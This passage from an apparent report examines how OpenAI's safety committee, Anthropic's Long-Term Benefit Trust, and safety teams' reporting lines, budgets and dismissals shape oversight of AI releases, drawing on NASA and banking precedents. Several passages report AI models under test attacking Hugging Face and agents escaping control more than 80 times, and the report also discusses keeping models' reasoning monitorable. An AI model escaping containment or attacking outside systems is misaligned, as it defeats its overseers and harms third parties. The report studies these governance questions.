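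The episode also leaves open whether a board can hold back a model. The directors removed a popular leader and explained very little. Employees who would resign over that might well have accepted a month's delay to a launch, particularly if the board had published its reasons. In the negotiations, the outgoing directors also got Altman to return without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, after the review.

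### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The committee had very little insulation from commercial pressure. Of the nine members whom OpenAI (2024) named, six worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These six were probably well informed, but they were reviewing their own work, and Altman was the others' boss. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

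That September the company made nearly the opposite choice. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four committee members, all outside directors: the chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning; D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. They received authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could order a delay alone. The new committee had more distance from management but still relied on it for much of its information, because executives would brief the members on tests of major models.

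In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in exchange for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, goes through these terms point by point. Several of them strengthen the committee's position:

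- The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its power to require safeguards or halt a release applies even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker notes.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board alone.
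- The company must provide the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI's best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony from the person most likely to know indicates that the committee is more than a formality. But the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accepted the committee's authority, or that it asked only for delays they could easily tolerate.

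Not For Private Gain welcomes the two delays but doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. Its members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

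The missing contract matters because the attorneys general's terms contain two different powers. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a release, the committee is a veto player and can stop a model by doing nothing. If the committee can only step in to require safeguards, the release goes ahead unless members learn of a problem in time and act.

The attack on Hugging Face revealed another possible gap. It came from models under test rather than from a release, so a committee that hears mainly about launches would have had little chance to intervene. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about this or earlier incidents.

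The committee may also hear less from staff than before. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and others, they warn that the handling of their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and they dispute this.

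Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that they are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were, and that Altman had selected the current board. His second claim is too broad, because D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still a director. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

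In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, a few weeks before the deadline.

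Christiano also brings technical knowledge that a lawyer or a general would have to get from staff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to have picked him. But he is only one member, so his presence is weak evidence of how the committee will vote.

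### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT is less directly involved in releases than the SSC and does not ordinarily review models for approval. Its main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a phased plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The Trust now has the right to elect and remove four of seven directors.

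Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before a listing, the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Trust's special shares carry no financial rights, so the trustees don't gain when the company's value rises.

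NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release he favours, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and those directors would have to win a vote before the launch. Even that might not be enough. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's filing requiring such decisions to go to the board.

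A vacancy weakened the Trust's majority for much of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May and that nobody had replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a release that summer, although on paper the Trust controlled the board.

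A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had earlier called it "pretty concerning" that the Trust had neither replaced two departed trustees nor filled a seat on the board. One of the two was Christiano, an original trustee. By late 2026 at least three of the original five had left. That is about one departure per seat every five years, close to the level at which Cukierman and his colleagues thought turnover began to signal a weak central bank. The comparison is loose, because Christiano left for a government post and nobody has shown that Anthropic forced any trustee out.

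In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic expects most changes to the Trust's terms to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the terms without the trustees' consent, and the necessary majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic justified this by calling the Trust an experiment that it might need to correct. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

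The listing seems to have changed who could override the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule them. If he is right, the Trust is well protected from outside investors but has rather little protection from the people who run the company. The Trust would matter much more if the founders and employees lost their special votes. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, this would happen after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds their special share.

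The Trust gained a more direct part in safety reviews in 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the trustees' approval for some Risk Reports, so they can't let those decisions pass by staying silent. The trustees can also request external reviews of Risk Reports, according to *The Filing*, but this is a blog post on thesythesis.ai and therefore weak evidence. Such a right would give the trustees information that Anthropic's executives had not prepared, though its value would depend on who chose the reviewer and whether Anthropic could refuse the request.

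Former trustees have spoken well of the company. Zachary Robinson, one of the original five, said in a farewell statement on Anthropic's website that he was impressed by how far its commitment to safety and public benefit had endured. He had seen more than any outside critic, but people rarely criticize a company in such statements. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That criticism is fair because the LTBT might have to judge technical evidence, though trustees without technical training could still choose directors who have it.

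The table compares the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman with the two bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| Part of insulation | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | SSC | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Directors chose their own successors | Members come from the Foundation's board, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees elect their successors for one-year terms; founders and employees may be able to overrule them |
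| Pay and shareholdings | Outside directors held no shares | OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy but has not published its details | No financial stake |
| Legal duty | The nonprofit's mission | The nonprofit's mission | To see that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests, the people it affects and its public purpose |
| Staff and budget | No known staff of its own | The company must provide both; no known dedicated staff in September 2026 | Not known |
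| Information | Mostly from executives | Briefings from executives; Kolter and Christiano observe the company's board | Advance notice of some major actions; possibly external reviews |
| Duty to act | None over releases | Unclear while the contract is unpublished | Must approve some Risk Reports |

### Too much insulation or too little

Most critics of the SSC and the LTBT want them to be more independent, but Fried thinks OpenAI's arrangement already allows too much independence. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that guardians whom investors can't remove may harm both the investors and the mission the guardians are supposed to protect.

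Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which they had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the company.

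Fried reads OpenAI's crisis the same way. He told Gioino that the 2023 directors did not trust Altman to run OpenAI safely, yet Altman is still there, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading researchers have left. He prefers Anthropic's design because a large majority of investors can end the Trust, a power he calls a kill switch. The trustees can push the company in a safer direction, but they know they "can't go too far".

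There are only two cases, and neither is clear. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the 2021 decision, but its shares also dropped in January 2022 because of an unpopular bid for another business. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if its directors had done nothing in 2023. It is also not obvious that either group was too insulated. Both lost because someone else could override them in practice, so their defeats could equally support giving guardians better protection or stronger allies.

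Fried's case for the kill switch also depends on the guardians' purpose. The threat of removal is useful if they exist to prevent rash gestures. But a safety body matters most when a model is both dangerous and extremely profitable, which is also when investors have the strongest reason to remove anyone who blocks its release. If founders and employees now control Anthropic's switch, the trustees will worry more about how founders and employees react than about how the market does. That might help in a dispute with outside investors, since many of the staff care about safety, but it would help much less if the founders themselves wanted the release.

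OpenAI has no such switch, but the terms that protect its SSC could still change. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock-market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

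## Reporting lines, budgets, pay and dismissal

The directors and trustees who oversee an AI developer depend on evidence that its employees prepare, and those employees have managers. A manager can change the evidence without asking anyone to lie. If Larkfield's head of product runs the testing team, she has four ways to influence what it reports:

- Tasks. She chooses what the team tests, so it may never look for a danger that she thinks unlikely.
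- Budget. She decides how many people and how much computing power the team gets. A team that can afford one week of tests will find only what one week of tests can show.
- Pay and promotion. A tester who hopes for promotion may write that the safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, rather than that one attack in ten gets through. Both statements are true, but the second is more likely to delay a launch.
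- Dismissal. A tester who fears for her job may mention a worry once in a meeting and never put it in writing.

Control over the team's tasks and budget mainly limits what it can find out, while control over its members' pay, promotion and dismissal affects how plainly they report their findings and whether they persist when someone disagrees.

### Rewards for what is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) how a reward for good work can leave an employer worse off. They considered an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks. If her employer can measure only one task, a stronger reward for that task draws her attention away from the others.

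Suppose a test engineer at Larkfield divides a 40-hour week between launch tests, which must be finished before a release, and an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has listed. She enjoys both but tires of each, so the nth hour of either task gives her 40−n points of satisfaction. Larkfield can count launch tests, and pays her a bonus worth b points for each hour she spends on them. She moves hours between the tasks until one more hour of either is worth the same to her. If she spends s hours on launch tests, this happens when 40−s+b = s, so s = 20+b/2.

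Suppose also that an hour of launch tests is worth $100 to Larkfield, and that each of the first 20 hours of searching in a week prevents $300 worth of harm.

| Bonus (b) | Hours on launch tests | Hours searching | Value of launch tests | Value of searching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

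The largest bonus doubles the output Larkfield can measure and halves the total value of her work. A fixed salary would be better, and Holmström and Milgrom recommend one when an unmeasurable task is important enough. Their advice assumes she will do some searching without a reward. The problem is also smaller if work on one task helps with the other, for example if launch tests often turn up unexpected dangers. Larkfield could pay her for each danger she reports, but that would give her a reason to report trivial ones.

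Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer dividing tasks between two people should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. This is an argument for keeping safety staff separate from staff who have launch targets.

Executives at OpenAI reportedly chose speed when two employees warned them, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, so it is several steps removed from the people involved. OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay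 of the breach, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is probably easier than live monitoring, because the designers know what happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful.

A tester paid in company shares gains from an early launch and loses if an accident ruins the company, but the gain usually comes sooner, and she may sell before any accident. Shares can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Altman apologised after Kelsey Piper reported this for Vox, and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

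### Risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer is the executive who monitors a bank's risks. Before the financial crisis, some reported to the chief executive and others to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether this made a difference in a sample of 372 US banks. It compares the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, and their profits relative to shareholders' capital, while allowing for features such as board size and the chief executive's shareholding.

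Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which in most cases meant losing less. Having more independent directors did not generally help.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored more than 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management, partly by comparing the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses during it.

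Both studies found correlations, which may have another cause. A cautious board might ask the risk officer to report to it and also insist on careful lending, in which case another bank would gain little by copying only the reporting line. Aebi and colleagues measured losses to shareholders, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people and might not affect the developer's share price. Their result is a good reason to ask whom a developer's head of safety reports to, but weak grounds for predicting how much changing the reporting line would help.

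### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the booster seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers attacked their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately, and during that discussion one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

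For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied years of NASA's engineering records and interviewed participants. Each time an earlier flight had damaged the seals, engineers and managers had examined the damage, found a reason to accept it, and flown again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the obvious explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to protect a schedule and a contract. By 1986 the managers could follow NASA's rules and still approve a dangerous launch, partly because the rules required numbers that the worried engineers did not have.

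If Vaughan is right, a new reporting line has limited value, because even a safety officer with separate pay might have accepted the damaged seals like everyone else. The presidential commission on the accident noted that nobody invited a safety officer to the discussion that evening, so NASA never found out whether one would have objected. Vaughan's account applies well to experts with a worry they can't quantify, such as the testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off. It can't show how often such worries prove right, because she studied one launch that ended in disaster.

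The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, again killing seven people. Foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. NASA was also working to a deadline for the International Space Station, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to it.

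The Board attributed part of the problem to the shuttle programme paying for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. Some people also held posts in both the programme and the safety organisation. Safety staff attended meetings about the foam but contributed little. The Board thought that pressure over cost and schedule could influence their judgement without anyone intending it, and did not accuse them of hiding anything. It recommended that NASA headquarters fund a separate engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs, and that the headquarters safety office take charge of the shuttle's safety staff.

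NASA's arrangement closely resembles that of an AI developer whose research division pays the people who test its models. But the Board inferred the effect of funding from how NASA was organised and what its staff said, and couldn't compare NASA with a similar agency whose safety staff were funded separately. It also found that the safety staff couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so separate funding would have helped only if it had also paid for that ability.

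### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI has also had a dispute about the budget of a safety team, Superalignment, which no longer exists. It created the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that July, the team would get 20 units in total, or 5 a year. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, those 5 units would be 2.5 per cent of that year's use.

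The team apparently didn't receive even that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI* gives his statement in Romanian). That month, citing people familiar with the team, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never kept the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team and said other research groups would absorb its work, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's leaders say they'll 'keep elevating' safety*.

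Whoever turned down those requests had authority over the team's research, but the public promise did not identify who would allocate the computing power. Other staff also left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable AI and that about 16 remained by August. He attributed this to people "individually giving up" rather than to a coordinated departure.

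### Safety moves into research

OpenAI has changed its safety teams' reporting line at least twice in 2026. In March the chief executive, Sam Altman, stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information. In July the chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026, relaying a report by Wired). *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint) says that Glaese reports to Chen. At least two managers with research duties therefore stand between the head of safety systems and Altman.

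Chen told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics respond that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Chen's explanation partly supports them, because more frequent releases leave less time for testing, and the research division he runs has an interest in keeping releases frequent.

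The Safety Advisory Group still advises the chief executive directly, outside the new reporting line, though Glaese and Chen presumably set the tasks and pay of many of the people who write the reports it reads. Jain gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that September. A safety unit inside research can therefore contribute to a decision against a release, at least when the research leaders don't strongly want it.

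Several safety leaders left the same summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures are weak evidence of pressure on safety staff in particular, because the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left around the same time.

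### Was there still a Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, was staying to work on AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays OpenAI's description of the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing.

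OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate subjects, and neither account suggests that the work stopped. The accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still make up one team. OpenAI did not say whether they share a budget, or whether anyone below Jain compares the risks across subjects. The change may have been smaller than the headlines implied. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI had already said in 2025 that its preparedness work was spread across several teams.

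Comparing risks across subjects matters because they add up. Suppose a company will accept a 2 per cent chance that a model causes severe harm, and each of three subject leaders finds a 1 per cent chance in her own area, so all three approve the model. If the risks are independent, the total is about 3 per cent, and only someone who sees all three findings will notice that it exceeds the limit. At OpenAI, Jain can make this comparison, but she also has to run the rest of the safety organisation.

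### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The events reportedly began in September, when an article about Astra described a design that makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the outside safety group Redwood Research.

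In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking the story. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and he says OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he consulted his managers, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for her access to be removed, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

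OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their full statement. The table sets out both sides' positions.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Korbak and Balesni believe that it was for their safety work | They broke policies on sensitive information, and safety concerns had nothing to do with it |
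| Did they share confidential information? | No | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Were the rules clear? | No, and practices that were normal in September became grounds for dismissal | Yes |
| Was there other misconduct? | They know of rumours about a board memo, but nobody raised this with them | Yes, a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes |

Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated before the dismissals, or that the people it dismissed had communicated with outside safety groups and openly criticised the company. OpenAI praised their willingness to "speak up and challenge ideas". Both sides say they support outside assessors and want to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

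Neither side has published enough to settle the rest. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason concerned how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him details (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). An employer may have good legal reasons for saying little, but the researchers can't answer an allegation OpenAI has not specified. The researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves, although Wang's account of the email includes a fact that could count against her. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop outside assessors. That fear has proved partly wrong, since OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

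It is also unclear who decided to dismiss them. The head of safety told Korbak the news, and research leaders defended the decision. But the security team had run the inquiry, and a more senior executive may have approved the result.

The dismissals can affect other employees whichever account is true. Suppose a tester thinks that discussing a doubt with an outside assessor has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a harm, and she values preventing it at 100 points. Speaking is then worth 10 points to her. If she counts losing her job as a loss of 300 points, she will speak only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below about 3 per cent. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong might raise their estimate from 1 per cent to 5 and stay silent. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi therefore treats clear written rules for working with outside groups, which the researchers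 had asked for, as an early test of OpenAI's intentions. Such rules would help even if the dismissals were fully justified.

Some staff will also remember that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers.

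### Inside research or apart from it

Safety staff who work inside a research division learn about problems earlier because they see failed experiments and hear colleagues' doubts. They can then suggest changes while those are still easy to make. A flaw that takes a day to correct early in training might delay a finished model by a month. Several safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information in 2024 that keeping Superalignment apart from other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it could set the two groups against each other.

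It is easier for a safety tester to refuse to approve a model when her manager isn't waiting to launch it. A tester in the research unit may have to tell the person who decides her promotion that his project must stop, and then keep working with the people whose launch she delayed.

A developer could get some of both advantages by seating testers with the researchers while a manager outside research controls the testers' budget, pay, promotion and dismissal. This resembles what the Columbia investigators recommended. The drawbacks are that a distant manager may misjudge the testers' work, and researchers can still withhold help from a tester they dislike. But the shuttle and bank evidence gives more reason to worry about who controls safety staff than about where they sit. OpenAI's reorganisation also moved that control towards research.

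### Three lines of defence

Banks and their auditors have a standard way of dividing this work, which they call the three lines of defence:

- The first line consists of the staff whose work creates a risk and who manage it from day to day, such as lenders at a bank.
- The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, monitor the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

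Jonas Schuett proposed adapting the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), with research and product teams as the first line. OpenAI's safety teams are hard to place because they help build safeguards, which is first-line work, and help judge whether those safeguards are adequate, which is second-line work. Since July they have also shared senior managers with the researchers they check.

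Many banks that used the three lines of defence model still failed or needed rescue in the financial crisis. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security, that responsibilities had blurred, and that staff who earned revenue had much higher status than those who checked them. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) adds that second-line staff often lacked both independence and the expertise to challenge the first line, and proposes treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line.

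Several lines can also create false confidence if they use the same evidence. Suppose each of three lines misses a dangerous flaw 20 per cent of the time. If they investigate independently, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third lines only read the first line's test report, they miss whatever it missed, and the figure stays at 20 per cent. An investigator should ask whether the second line can run its own tests and who pays for the computing power.

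## Who can speak for and bind the company

The person who makes a promise for a company may have no control over whether it is kept. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but other people in the company allocated the computers and reportedly turned down the team's requests.

Suppose Larkfield's spokesman says that outside evaluators will start work in May. He is announcing a decision he may have had no part in making. If the chief executive posts that evaluators will always be welcome at Larkfield, she is promising how the company will act. If she signs an agreement with an evaluator, she legally binds the company, and a court can make it perform the agreement or pay damages. Other staff then have to carry out the agreement, and any of them can delay it. The evaluator can't begin until the security team issues her an account, the lawyers settle what she may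 publish, and a research manager finds time for her questions.

### Authority to make a contract

A person has actual authority to bind a company if the company has given it to her, expressly or as a normal part of her job. She has apparent authority if the company has led an outsider to reasonably believe that she has actual authority. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director hired architects while acting as managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that role. The company had to pay the architects because its board had let him act as managing director.

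The impression of authority has to come from the company. If Larkfield's head of testing tells an evaluator that she can promise access to every model, her claim alone doesn't create that impression. An outsider who knows that someone lacks authority also can't rely on the appearance of it. For example, anyone who has read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would struggle to claim that a member of the company's Safety Advisory Group could promise to withhold a model.

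A chief executive can normally agree to an outside assessment on the company's behalf, but that authority alone doesn't make her posts contracts. Courts also look for definite terms, an intention to be bound, and usually something given in exchange. A promise to the public occasionally meets these requirements. In 1892, the English Court of Appeal made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a customer who caught influenza after using its device as directed. The company had advertised that reward and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. A post offering "evaluators" better access, without saying which evaluators or on what terms, would be much harder to enforce.

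### Whose wrongdoing counts as the company's

Criminal law has its own rules on attribution, because many offences depend on what someone knew or intended. English courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind", the few people at the top who could be treated as the company itself. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, after the shop manager failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was not Tesco's directing mind. Tesco had taken reasonable care to supervise its shops, so it could blame him and escape conviction.

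This rule favours large companies, because their directors delegate more. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach. Two investment managers had used Meridian's money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without making the legally required disclosure. Meridian's board knew nothing about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that whose knowledge counts should depend on the purpose of the particular law. A duty to disclose share purchases would achieve little if a company could avoid it by keeping its directors ignorant, so the managers' knowledge was enough.

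The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 went further for economic crimes such as fraud, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within her actual or apparent authority. "Senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business, whatever her title, so it could include a head of safety. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed extending this rule to all offences. An investigator should check which version applied on the date of the conduct.

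These are English rules, but most frontier developers are American. US federal courts can generally convict a company for a crime by any employee who was doing her job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. Federal prosecutors therefore have less need to identify the decision unit before charging a company, though they still have to prove what some employee did and knew.

### When a public statement is misleading

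SB 53 forbids frontier developers in California to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. If Larkfield's chief executive sincerely says in March that evaluators will arrive in May, cancelling the visit in April doesn't make her statement a lie. A claim about current practice, such as "We monitor every test", is easier to challenge because an investigator can compare it with what Larkfield was doing that day.

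California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI relies heavily on statements of this second kind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strict control over its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

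The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, without proving that a particular executive meant to deceive. SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a case under it would focus more on the person who made the statement.

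A company can also make statements through its chief executive's personal social media account. In 2013, Tesla told investors that it might publish company news through Elon Musk's Twitter account. When Musk posted in August 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk for misleading investors and Tesla for failing to control his posts. Each paid $20 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by investors, a jury found neither liable in 2023.

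The table applies these rules to three common kinds of statement.

| Statement | Does it bind the company by contract? | When could the company be liable for it? |
|---|---|---|
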